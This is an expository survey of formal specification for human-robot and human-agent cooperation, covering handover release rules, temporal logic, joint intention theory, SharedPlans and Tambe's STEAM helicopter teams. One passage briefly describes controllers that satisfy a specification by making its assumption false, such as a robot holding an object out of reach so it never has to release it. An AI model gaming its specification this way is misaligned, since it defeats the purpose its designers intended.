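# Specifying and Reasoning about Cooperation between People and Autonomous Systems

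## What it means to specify cooperation between people and machines

Engineers increasingly build autonomous systems (machines or programs that can act with little or no human supervision) to work alongside people. For example, a care robot helps someone dress, or a software agent works with a customer to sort out a booking. Specifying cooperation means stating precisely what the person and the machine should do together, so that somebody can check whether the machine does its part. Most of the difficulties come from the human rather than the machine. The subject draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic and proof to establish how a system will behave, and on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots act around each other.

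A handover is one of the smallest examples of cooperation between a person and a machine. A robot carries an object to a person and holds it out. The person puts a hand on the object and hesitates. Should the robot let go?

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, watched 68 people take back an object from a robot none of them had handled before. The robot moved to a fixed pose, asked aloud for the person to take the object, and opened its gripper once a sensor in its wrist measured a pull of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. Otherwise it opened the gripper ten seconds after the request. Some people gripped and pulled, and had the object within three seconds. Others pulled weakly or not at all while they worked out how the release operated, then pulled harder. Still others held on without pulling until the ten seconds ran out.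 A few of them told the robot to let go, but speech did not trigger the release.

The robot followed its own rule every time, but a person who has a firm hold of the object and has just told the robot to let go would probably say it acted incorrectly. To settle the matter, somebody has to state what counts as having taken the object, how long the robot may hold on after that, what it may assume the person will do, and whether dropping the object is worse than not letting go. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines the physical exchange as starting when the receiver first touches the object and ending when the giver has fully released it. When the robot should let go between those two points is still an open question.

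The rule for when a robot should let go of an object can greatly affect whether a handover succeeds. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) compared three such rules with 12 blindfolded participants and 30 rigid objects, counting a handover as successful if the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release. A robot that let go as soon as the contact force passed 1 newton succeeded in 67.5% of handovers and often dropped things early. A robot that waited for the person to take about 80% of the weight succeeded in 65.0%, releasing light objects too soon and holding on to heavy ones that people were already gripping. Under the third rule, which the paper proposes, the robot moves the object slightly up and down and measures the resistance, because a firm grip resists in both directions and an accidental touch does not. It lets go only when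 its model gives a 99% probability that the hand can support half the object's weight and also push back with half a newton in either direction. This rule succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, but participants gave it 63.5 on a 100-point usability scale, compared with 67.9 for the 1-newton rule. That difference is too small to be reliable with twelve participants, but it illustrates that avoiding drops and being pleasant to use are separate requirements.

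### Writing a requirement down and checking it

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, against which engineers can build it or check it. A common language for the purpose is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, or before something else. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", two requirements on the robot come out as

- no drops: G (release ⇒ grip)
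- no clinging: G (grip ⇒ F release)

Under the no-drops rule, the robot releases only when the person has a firm grip. This is a safety property, which in computer science means a requirement that something bad never happens. Under the no-clinging rule, whenever the person has a firm grip, the robot eventually releases. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. It has the form that *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) calls the response pattern, in which an event P is always followed by an event Q.

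Even formulas this short are easy to get wrong. "Eventually" carries no deadline, so a robot that lets go a week later still satisfies the no-clinging rule. Signal temporal logic, a related logic for continuous measurements, lets a designer add a time limit such as "within two seconds". The word "until" causes a worse problem, because under the standard definition, set out in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), "A until B" is true only if B happens at some point. A designer might naturally require the robot to hold the object until the person grips it. If the person walks away without ever gripping it, the robot has violated its specification, even if it keeps holding the object.

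Verification means checking a design against a specification. In model checking, a program searches all the behaviours of a model for one that violates the specification and returns any it finds as a counterexample. In theorem proving, a person or program derives the specified property from axioms. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021) also includes testing and runtime monitoring, in which software watches the running robot for violations and can stop it. Less exhaustive methods can handle more realistic systems. Testing can handle the most complex systems but gives no formal guarantee.

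In strategy synthesis, the engineer supplies the specification and a model of the surroundings, and an algorithm computes a rule of action that meets the specification, if there is one. A specification is realisable when some system could satisfy it whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions. Suppose the robot must eventually release the object but must never release it unless the person has a firm grip. This specification is unrealisable, because the person may never take hold. It becomes realisable if we assume that the person will sooner or later grip the object firmly and not slacken before the release, because the robot can then wait for the grip before letting go. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) mentions a similar problem with a warehouse robot that was required never to hit a wall. The synthesis program was given no assumptions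 about walls, so it allowed for walls that move and strike the robot, and reported that no implementation existed.

When a specification says that the system will do its job if its surroundings behave as assumed, a machine can satisfy it by making the assumption false. A robot that keeps the object just out of the person's reach never drops it, and never has to release it because the person never grips it. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, review this loophole and report a related one from their own experiments on synthesised robot controllers, which included flights with a small drone. Some specifications were realisable, but the computed strategies could enter loops from which the designer's goal could not be reached. Their software therefore checks each strategy after synthesis and does not build a controller from one with such a loop. When the surroundings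 include a person, an assumption often fails because the person did something reasonable.

Formulas in this form of temporal logic are either true or false, whereas a Markov decision process uses probabilities. An agent chooses actions, outcomes follow by chance, and rewards and penalties add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot feels a hand on the object. If it releases now, there is a 70% chance that the person has the object, which earns 10 points, and a 30% chance that it falls, which loses 20. The average is 7 − 6 = 1 point. Waiting a second loses 1 point, but there is then a 90% chance that the grip is firm and the robot releases for 10 points. Otherwise the hand goes away and nothing more happens. The average is 9 − 1 = 8, so the robot should wait. For a soft toy and a person in a hurry, the penalty might be 1 for a drop and 5 for waiting, and releasing at once is then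 better, by 6.7 to 4. This small model represents the person only by the probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The no-drops formula forbids any fall, whereas the decision process only penalizes it. Engineers can also combine the two and compute strategies for a decision process under a temporal-logic requirement.

### The same scene by outcomes and by agents

A goal-based approach describes cooperation by what it should achieve, and the designer then divides the work among the partners. In the handover, the object should go from gripper to hand without touching the floor, within, say, five seconds of the first contact. The robot must bring the object within reach, hold it until the person's grip is firm, and let go within a second after that. The person must take a firm grip. Some logics can also express the outcome as a joint ability. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of alternating-time temporal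 logic, which can express that two agents together can ensure that a system never fails.

In the agent-based approach, the designer describes each partner by its beliefs, goals and rules of action, and derives their joint behaviour from those descriptions. The awkward case from the experiment by Khanna and colleagues can be described this way. The person wants the object, believes that the robot will let go by itself or on command, and follows the rule "hold still and wait". The robot has the goal of a safe transfer, a sensor reading that it treats as "not ready yet", and the rule "hold until pulled". From these descriptions, the designer can work out that both will wait, and that telling people to pull is an easy fix.

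The goal-based account could have recorded the failure, since five seconds passed, but it does little to explain why it happened. Its advantage is that anyone can check it with a video camera, which isn't possible for an account that depends on beliefs. To use the agent-based account, a designer needs a partner model, a representation of what the person wants, can do and is likely to do, and the derived behaviour is only as good as that model. Sogokon and colleagues note that anyone who means to treat an autonomous system as they would a human may want to reason about its beliefs to judge whether its actions were justified. A robot that let go because it had good reason to believe the person's grip was firm, but was wrong, would be judged differently from one that let go at random, even though the cup breaks in both cases.

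Tumova and colleagues make a similar distinction for teams of robots. In top-down synthesis, engineers write one specification for the whole team and then decompose it. In the bottom-up approach, they give each robot its own specification, and the team's behaviour emerges from these and from coordination rules. The parallel with people is imperfect because a designer can assign a robot its share of the task but can only assume that a person will do theirs.

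### Cooperation and collaboration

Cooperation, in the broad sense, is acting in ways that fit with and help another's actions. Collaboration is the narrower case in which partners cooperate towards a joint goal, with some shared plan or commitment. This is one reasonable way to distinguish the two, but authors differ.

*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) distinguishes cooperation, which is parallel effort by largely autonomous parties, from collaboration, which needs deeper integration and mutual influence. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) follows earlier work by Lee and colleagues in describing three levels. Coordination synchronises tasks and resources, cooperation adds negotiation over conflicts between individual and collective goals, and collaboration builds on both. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) instead treats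 coordination and cooperation as the two requirements for collaboration. Coordination settles who does what and in which order, while cooperation depends on each party having an incentive to put the common goal first. For example, drivers coordinate by settling on a side of the road, and they cooperate by staying on it even when crossing over would get them past the traffic. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses a definition from evolutionary theory, in which a cooperative act benefits someone else at some loss to the actor.

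The three tests give different results for the handover. Ortenzi and colleagues call it a collaborative joint action, and it probably passes the mutual-influence test, since each party's movements depend on the other's. By the incentive test, it poses hardly any cooperation problem, because both parties are there to transfer the object and only the timing needs coordinating. To apply the evolutionary test, one would first have to explain what a robot gives up by waiting. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the field lacks a unified definition, while *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that researchers apply a single definition of teaming to very different kinds of team. Philosophers' accounts of shared intention also disagree. The choice of term determines what an engineer has to specify. If the term requires only that actions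 fit together, the formulas can be limited to grips and releases. If it requires a jointly held goal, that goal has to appear in the description of both partners, and the designer must find a way to represent it.

### What the machine does not know about its partner

Abeywickrama and colleagues listed ten open challenges in a roadmap that came out of a workshop in September 2021 and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2024. The group included psychologists and a sociologist as well as computer scientists. Their first challenge is how to specify human behaviour for cooperation with autonomous systems. People act differently from one another, which makes their behaviour uncertain. The group thought a purely behaviourist description, in which each action is a response to a stimulus, was too restrictive. They preferred joint action, in which what the person understands about the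 machine matters as well as what the machine registers about the person. They also considered social identity as a model of how people behave. On this view, cooperation arises from a shared understanding between the partners, which they write is a challenge to specify.

Under the UK Highway Code, for example, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a driverless car follows this rule depends on what the other driver might do, so the designer has to make an assumption about that driver, and the car's safety depends on that assumption.

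They deliberately put off formalising such specifications until people better understood what trustworthiness requires. That informal stage has lasted a long time. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) still found requirements scattered across research papers, standards and regulatory guidance, with no common framework. They collected 361 requirements from 14 sources and sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on a separate set of 448 requirements and could place 412 of them.

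It helps to split uncertainty about human behaviour into three parts: what the partner wants, what the partner can do, and what the partner believes about the machine. These are easy to confuse because they can produce the same signal. Suppose again that a hand rests on the object and does not pull. The person may have brushed against it without wanting it, may want it but not yet be able to bear the weight, or may have it firmly and be waiting for the robot to let go, because they believe that robots do so when told. The robot should withdraw in the first case, keep supporting the object in the second, and release it in the third. A force threshold cannot separate these cases. The probing robot of Li and colleagues does better because it tests directly whether the hand can hold the object, and a person can pass without knowing that there is a test. The person's beliefs about the release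 rule therefore stop mattering. This works well for handing over a cup, but few tasks allow it.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues discuss all three, though not under these names. Their example for ability is rehabilitation, where a robot must keep a patient upright but otherwise not interfere, because too much help defeats the therapy and too little leads people to give up. People's expectations also vary with their background, so some want an assertive robot and others a reserved one. In social tasks, such as a kiosk robot directing a traveller through an airport, each partner needs some idea of what the other believes, wants and is trying to achieve.

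### Why guarantees are rare

Engineers routinely prove that an aircraft's control system switches correctly from take-off to cruise and is never in take-off and landing mode at once. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask why models of human-robot interaction usually lack comparable proofs. Part of their answer is that researchers in the field are used to testing their algorithms on people and measuring the results, and have seldom written the specification of correct behaviour that a proof requires.

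The standard technique is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the engineer proves that the system behaves properly provided its input meets a stated condition. When a system interacts with a person, its input is the person's behaviour. If that behaviour violates the condition, the proof no longer guarantees anything about what happens next. Widening the condition to cover anything a person might do may make the specification unrealisable, as with the moving walls. A narrow condition makes the proof easy but describes hardly anybody. There is no model of a typical human comparable to the single model that serves for every robot of a given type.

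People also change over time. They grow less cautious with a machine as they get used to it, they tire during the day, and their abilities may improve or decline over months. Within a single session of the handover experiment, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took objects over repeated handovers, and 27 of those switched between pulling and merely holding on. An assumption that fits someone's first handover can therefore be wrong by the fourth. The robot's own behaviour is part of the cause, so the model would also have to include the feedback between robot and person.

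Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic, but argue that writing out the assumptions is still useful because it exposes the limits of a guarantee and helps designers build systems that degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) proves some properties of a safety monitor for robots that work beside people, including that the monitor prevents the robot from continuing when that would be unsafe and intervenes no more than necessary. The monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The paper demonstrates the monitor on a collaborative assembly task and leaves risk assessment that allows for uncertainty, prediction of what comes next, and deployment on physical robots to future work.

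## A convoy and a helicopter company: defining commitment to a shared goal

If collaboration requires a jointly held goal, a designer has to state what it takes for two partners to hold one. It is not enough for each to intend to reach the goal and know that the other does too. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows this with an example about two drivers and gives a formal definition that takes the agent-based approach.

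### Two drivers with the same intention

Two people set off in separate cars, with one leading the way until the other knows how to get home. Both intend this, and they mutually believe that they do, meaning each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Each will do their part as long as the other does.

Suppose the leader realises on the road that they don't know where the follower lives. A rational agent gives up a goal it believes is impossible, and nothing in the agreement stops the leader from speeding away and leaving the follower puzzled. Or suppose the follower recognises a street and now knows the way. The follower then considers the goal reached and may pull over, regardless of what the leader thinks.

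The convoy can fall apart even when both drivers are considerate and neither has made such a discovery, because each knows that the other might have. If the leader makes a turn, the follower may take it as a sign that the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. Even a follower who never misreads the leader has to worry about being misread, and may keep a failing car going for fear that the leader will think a stop means leaving the convoy. Each driver can also worry about the other's worries, and so on without limit.

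Levesque and colleagues contrast the convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers also coordinate, through signs and rules of the road, without being a team. They expect more of drivers in a convoy, who should signal when it is time to start, stay in sight of each other, and not pull over without telling the other. The follower should signal once they recognise the way home, and until then the leader should assume that the follower is still behind. A good definition of acting together would imply all of these expectations, so the drivers wouldn't have to agree on each one separately.

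### From a persistent goal to a joint one

The definition starts with a single agent, x, and something x wants to be true, p. It uses F for "eventually" and G for "always", as in the handover formulas. The agent has p as a persistent goal if

- x believes that p is false,
- x has the goal that p eventually be true, F p, and
- x keeps this goal until x believes that p is true, or that p will never be true (G ¬p), or that q is false.

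Here q is the reason for having the goal. Someone hurrying home to meet a visitor can stop hurrying once they learn that the visitor isn't coming. Levesque and colleagues describe the agent as "fanatically" committed apart from this escape clause. Their "until" is weaker than the standard one, which causes trouble for a robot whose receiver walks away. The agent can't drop the goal before it holds one of the three beliefs, but it doesn't ever have to come to hold one.

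A natural first attempt at a joint definition treats the pair as one agent and replaces "belief" with "mutual belief" throughout. The partners would then mutually believe that p is false and that both want p to be true. They would keep this mutual goal until they mutually believed that p was achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

This definition fails when one partner learns something the other doesn't. If the leader privately comes to believe that the goal is impossible, the leader has to drop it, and the two no longer have a mutual goal. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until both mutually believe the goal is impossible, and the follower has heard nothing. Since the definition depends on what happens later, this means the pair never had a joint goal in the first place. Releasing the partners whenever their mutual belief lapses wouldn't work either, because any doubt about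 what the other driver was doing would then end the agreement, which is how the convoy broke up.

The trouble is that a team can know less than its members. When one agent discovers that its goal is impossible, it thereby knows enough to give up. When a member of a team discovers the same thing, the team doesn't yet know. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weaker state for the individual member. Agent x has p as a weak goal relative to y in any of three cases:

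- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually;
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

The final definition puts the weak goal into the last clause of the failed one. With MB for mutual belief, x and y have p as a joint persistent goal if

- MB(¬p),
- MB(x and y each have the goal F p), and
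- MB(x and y each have p as a weak goal) lasts until MB(p), or MB(G ¬p), or MB(¬q).

Each partner in a joint commitment can therefore assume only that the other is either still working on the goal or trying to let them know why not.

Levesque and colleagues derive several theorems from this. If x and y are the same agent, the joint goal reduces to the ordinary persistent goal. If they are different agents, each has p as their own persistent goal, so neither can stop just because they suspect the other has stopped. The most useful theorem concerns the private discovery that ruined the first attempt, and it applies to the convoy as follows.

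1. The leader comes to believe that the goal is impossible, and drops it. The joint persistent goal no longer holds either, since one partner has given it up.
2. There is still no mutual belief that the goal is impossible. The last clause of the definition therefore remains in force, and the leader must still have a weak goal.
3. Two of the three forms of weak goal are closed to someone who believes that the goal will never be achieved.
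4. What remains is the goal of making the impossibility mutually believed, and the leader has to keep it until that has happened.

The proof assumes that the leader will not change their mind. A parallel theorem covers a partner who discovers that the goal has been achieved. The convoy version shows that a follower who now knows the way must let the leader know this before driving home.

The theory therefore predicts communication, because two people in separate cars seldom come to believe something mutually unless one of them signals. If they are together when the event happens, they may not need a message. Levesque and colleagues use the same idea to explain why contracts normally have concrete deliverables. Someone who fulfils a contract must also be prepared to show that they have, so a contract merely to think about something would be strange.

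They extend the definition to joint intention, a joint persistent goal of doing an action together, with the agents mutually believing throughout that they are doing it together. The requirement of mutual belief explains why people working together exchange small signals, such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way, which maintain that belief.

The leader arguably has reason to keep leading while suspecting that the follower has turned off, because the follower is committed to ending the leader's wasted effort, and because no joint project would survive if everybody quit at the first suspicion. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes this as an exchange in which agents accept the overhead of a joint activity and get some protection against failures and misunderstandings. The definition does not help the parties get started, though. If either suspects the other's goals,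 or merely believes that the other is suspicious, they lack the mutual belief that a joint commitment requires. Levesque and colleagues thought that many international treaties were in this predicament.

### SharedPlans: intending that a partner succeed

A joint persistent goal commits partners to the outcome and to reporting on it. It does not specify who does what, or what one partner should do when the other gets into difficulty. SharedPlans, the main rival theory, is largely about these questions. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) builds collaboration from individual intentions and mutual belief, without any joint attitude, as the philosopher Michael Bratman had also proposed.

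They need two kinds of intention. An agent can *intend to* do only its own actions, and only those it believes it can do. Such an intention commits the agent to working out how to act, and eventually to acting. An agent can also *intend that* something be the case, including that someone else succeed. Intending that someone else succeed doesn't oblige the agent to plan the other's work, but it rules out getting in the way and gives the agent a reason to help.

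Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. There is only one lasagna pan. The theory has an axiom that an agent can't hold two intentions it believes to conflict, so Kate can't settle on spinach squares if they need the same pan. Her general intention that the two of them make dinner would not rule out the spinach squares, because Dan could make spaghetti instead. Her more specific intention about Dan's lasagna makes their separate plans compatible.

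A recipe, in this theory, is a set of actions and constraints that together amount to doing the larger action. A group has a full SharedPlan when

- its members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group do the action,
- they mutually believe in one recipe for it,
- for each step, a member or subgroup has a complete plan to carry it out, or the group has a complete plan for getting an outsider to do so, and
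- the other members intend that whoever does the step be able to do it.

No member needs to know the whole plan. Dan has to believe that Kate has a way of making the appetizer and can carry it out, but he needn't know what it is. Both must know the recipe for the dessert, however.

People rarely have a full plan before they start, and Grosz and Kraus spend much of their paper on partial ones. The recipe may have gaps, the plans for some steps may be unfinished, and some steps may not yet be assigned to anyone. Kate can plan the appetizer without a recipe if she has a way to find one, such as calling her mother or looking in a cookbook. To count as having a SharedPlan, the group must have a full plan for completing the partial one, so it must already know how it will decide the rest. Because plans can be partial, Kate may not know that Dan's lasagna calls for mushrooms and may use them all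 up. This violates no axiom, because the axiom about conflicts forbids only those that an agent is aware of.

Another axiom leads agents to help each other. An agent must consider an action if it intends that something be so, doesn't believe that it is, and believes the action could bring it about. If Kate thinks Dan may not manage the main course because he has to collect his child, she will consider collecting the child herself. A further axiom covers how much of a burden an action would be, and explains why Dan chops an extra onion for Kate while chopping his own.

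Communication needs no separate rule, because it is a way of helping. Suppose Dan finds that he can't make the lasagna. He still intends that he and Kate make dinner, which is now in doubt. If he believes that telling Kate would help to rescue the dinner, he must consider telling her, and will normally do so. If Dan instead loses interest in the dinner, he no longer has the intention that gave him a reason to tell Kate. He will tell her only if he has another reason, such as wanting her to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus regard this as an advantage over what they call the "strong and rigid" communication requirement of Levesque and colleagues. They observe that some people explain themselves when they pull out and others don't, and that designers can build agents of either sort.

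The stricter rule looks like the better default for a machine that works with a person. The convoy definition was meant to exclude a partner who leaves without telling the other, and it is hard to think of a care robot that should be allowed to do this. SharedPlans later moved some way toward the stricter rule. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, by Grosz and Hunsberger, revises the theory so that members may update their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with the group's decisions. Otherwise one member might come to intend a dinner at Martha's house while the other intends a dinner at Larry's.

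### The same message from a scout

Both groups meant their theories as specifications for designing agents, not as logic for a program to run directly. Tambe used them that way in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* in 1997. Tambe's agents were pilots in a military training simulator. In one kind of mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts go ahead to look at the position from which the company will attack. When the scouts finish, they have to tell the others.

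With joint intentions, the derivation is short. The scouting is part of a team activity in which some members look and the rest wait. When a scout finishes, that scout privately believes that the team's goal has been achieved, and is therefore committed to making this belief mutual. The waiting pilots are out of sight, so the scout tells them by radio.

With SharedPlans, the scout has to think about what comes next. It intends that the company fly forward to the attack position, but believes the company can't do this until everyone knows the scouting is complete. Sending the message would remove this obstacle, so the scout considers doing so and then sends it.

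Both routes produce the same message, but the second takes more reasoning because the scout must know which step follows and what that step depends on. The second route can also lead the scout to share more information. The company needs the enemy's coordinates to choose good positions, and a scout who intends that the attack succeed has a reason to pass them on. Joint intention theory only gives the scout a reason to report that the scouting is finished. Tambe used joint intention theory and had a designer declare by hand which later steps need which information. The agent attaches that information when it announces that a step has ended.

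### STEAM and the helicopter company

Tambe's system, STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), grew out of failure. The first version of the pilots had coordination plans written specially for their missions, for example a rule that a scout reports back after scouting. This was adequate for two or three helicopters. As the teams grew and human pilots began to specify more complex missions, demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996 kept producing breakdowns that nobody had foreseen. Tambe lists nine, among them these:

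- The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.
- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot finished processing its orders before the rest and set off for the battle position without them.
- Everyone but the scout crashed or was shot down. The scout did its scouting anyway and then waited for a company that no longer existed.
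- One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.
- All the helicopters ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that the mission was over.

The commander and the pilot who destroyed the vehicle were in the same position as the convoy's drivers. Each knew something about the team's goal that the others didn't, and nothing obliged them to share it. More special-purpose plans could have fixed these failures, but only after each one had occurred in a run.

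STEAM instead gives every pilot the same general rules about teamwork. Each pilot marks which of its activities belong to the team and keeps a record, called the team state, of what the team is supposed to believe mutually. The pilots share no memory, so each has its own copy. A pilot can end a team activity only by updating the team state. If a pilot privately learns something that ends the activity and isn't in the team state, it acquires the goal of telling the others, so the commander can't just go home without telling them.

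To begin a team activity, the pilots first establish a commitment:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to start the activity and commits itself to it. If the commitment is not in place within a time limit, the leader repeats the request.
2. The other pilots wait for the request, then broadcast in turn that they are committed too.
3. Once all of them have confirmed, the joint intention exists and they begin.

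This keeps a fast pilot from leaving early. A pilot that has made or accepted the request must tell the others if it finds the activity pointless, even before everyone has confirmed. The protocol settles disagreements by having subordinates conform to the leader's choice. Tambe leaves negotiation to future work.

The case of the scout on the hillside requires another mechanism, because the scout can no longer report anything. STEAM lets the designer state how a team activity depends on the roles in it. For example, scouting while the others wait requires both the scouts and the waiting pilots. If the scouts are lost, the remaining pilots infer that the activity can't succeed and look for someone to take over the role. If they find nobody, they conclude that the mission has failed and return to base. This part of STEAM draws more on SharedPlans, which addresses steps that no one has yet taken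 on.

### When it is worth speaking

A team that announced the start and end of every joint activity would fill the radio with messages, and in a hostile environment each message can be a risk. STEAM therefore lets a pilot stay silent when the others probably know already. Let τ be the probability that teammates do not know a fact, C_mt the cost to the team if it miscoordinates as a result, and C_c the cost of sending a message. If the benefit of ending the activity properly is B, speaking is worth B − C_c and silence is worth B − τ × C_mt on average. The benefit cancels out, and the pilot should speak only if

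τ × C_mt > C_c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 chance that the others don't know, that miscoordination would mean a loss of 50, and that sending a message would mean a loss of 10. The expected loss from silence is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so the pilot speaks. If the chance were 0.1, the expected loss would be 5 and the pilot would say nothing. STEAM used only the values low, medium and high rather than numbers like these. In good visibility its pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, since everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, although the others have probably seen them too, because a misunderstanding would do great harm.

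An extended rule covers a pilot that is unsure whether the news ends the activity. Suppose a tank has an even chance of blocking the route, and calling off the flight plan needlessly carries a penalty of 20. The gain from speaking falls to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, while the cost rises to 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the pilot does not call off the plan. It can instead report the threat in a milder message that doesn't end the activity.

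Tambe argues that this selectivity doesn't violate the theory, because joint intentions commit agents to reaching mutual belief, not to talking. That is true, but a low τ only means that the others probably know the fact. It doesn't show that each of them knows that the rest know, and that sort of doubt caused the convoy drivers' trouble. STEAM reduces communication by giving up some of the protection that the definition offers.

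### What the evaluation showed

STEAM had 283 general rules. Tambe developed them for the attack missions, then reused them all, without adding coordination rules, in a second domain where escort helicopters protect troop transports. In the third domain, simulated football in the RoboCup tournament, the players used 110 of the rules, or 38%. The players judged positions and movements too poorly to recognise, for instance, that a pass had failed, so the rules for monitoring roles and repairing the team lacked much of the information they needed. The reuse figures are good evidence that much of teamwork can be written down independently of the task, but two of the three tasks were helicopter missions in the same simulator.

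To test the communication rule, Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters on the attack mission under six conditions. One team used the rule, the second always communicated, and the third sent messages only when miscoordination would do serious harm. The first team completed the mission every time. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for communicating rose, and more when poor visibility made it likely that pilots had missed something. The team that always communicated also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run it in real time. The third team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions, because it didn't send a message whose absence would do only moderate harm by its estimate. In one of the other conditions, which Tambe designed to get this team past that point, all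 the pilots could hear messages previously meant only for the commander. The team then reached the battle position, but some of its members were stranded there because other key messages were still missing.

In the transport mission, however, the team that rarely communicated succeeded with just one or two messages, far fewer than the team using the rule. It failed only after Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point. One or two messages were enough when everything went to plan, which suggests that STEAM still sent more than necessary.

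All three teams ran on STEAM, so these experiments measure the value of selective communication, not of the underlying theory. As evidence for the theory, Tambe reports that the new pilots avoided almost all of the earlier breakdowns in benchmark runs and took part in about ten military exercises, where the human pilots who had set the missions reviewed them favourably. By one estimate, reproducing just the selective communication by hand could have taken over a hundred special-purpose operators. STEAM also made changes easier. When the experts wanted the company to go around enemy vehicles instead of over them, the programmers still had to write the evasive manoeuvre, but they added just one condition to end the flight plan, and STEAM informed everybody.

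### When a message may not arrive

Everything so far depends on partners being able to reach mutual belief. *On Acting Together* assumes that they always can, and sets aside cases where communication is impossible. In the same year, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that such an assumption is false for many real systems.

They study common knowledge, which has the same endless structure as mutual belief but applies only to facts that are true. It requires more than everybody knowing the fact. For example, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's mud, so both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice can't see her own forehead, so for all she knows, she is clean and Bob sees no mud. She therefore doesn't know that Bob knows somebody is muddy. When their father says aloud in front of both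 of them that somebody is muddy, it becomes common knowledge. If he then asks whether they know their own state, they can work it out from each other's answers. Whispering the fact to each child separately would have told them nothing new.

Networked computers, or pilots on a radio, have no such father. Halpern and Moses use the problem of two generals on opposite hilltops who must attack together or not at all, and who can communicate only by a messenger who may not get through. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general sends back a confirmation, and now needs to know that the confirmation arrived. Each successful trip adds one more level of "knows that the other knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many. *Common knowledge revisited* states that if communication is not guaranteed, nothing can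 become common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without any communication. Generals who are sure to attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking, so no exchange of messages can make them sure.

In the convoy example, the follower recognises the way home and flashes the headlights, but doesn't know whether the leader saw. The leader taps the brakes in reply, but may wonder whether the follower noticed. Under a strict reading of the definition, the follower's commitment lasts until there is mutual belief, so the two could keep signalling all the way to the follower's home, whereas real drivers flash once or twice and turn off.

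There are several ways to soften this. Halpern and Moses show that partners can often attain weaker states, which correspond to coordinating their actions eventually or within a bounded time. These states are enough for many tasks, such as driving in a convoy, where both drivers don't need to stop at the same instant. Levesque and colleagues point to their escape clause q, which could include an expiry date. That seems the most practical remedy, because partners who have agreed on a time and have reliable clocks don't need a message to know when it has passed.

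Unlike knowledge, mutual belief can be false, so a team whose members all assume that every broadcast gets through can reach it after a single message. Halpern and Moses consider such an assumption safe when nothing the participants will ever encounter contradicts it. STEAM works in nearly this way, since its decision rule assumes reliable communication and a broadcast is enough to update the team state. One of the nine breakdowns occurred when two companies accidentally shared radio channels and a commander's first message was lost. STEAM handles that case by having the leader repeat the request, but Tambe acknowledges that reaching mutual belief over uncertain channels remains an open problem. The guarantee that the theorem about private discoveries gives STEAM therefore depends on reliable radio communication.

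### Electric Elves: people on the team

The pilots had another advantage over most human-machine teams because they were all built to the same theory. They ran the same rules, confirmed requests when asked and deferred to the leader. To estimate what a teammate knew, a pilot assumed that helicopters in the same place could see the same things. None of this carries over to a human teammate. Grosz and Kraus warn that designers can't add the capacity for collaboration later and must build it in from the start, which is sound advice for the machine but doesn't change the human partner.

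*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute that put people on the team. Almost a dozen assistants ran continuously from June to December 2000, each acting for one person in the office. Each assistant, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer its user to give a research presentation, order lunch, and track the user's location and post it on a web page. The assistants reached users through workstations, mobile phones and Palm handhelds, some of which had GPS.

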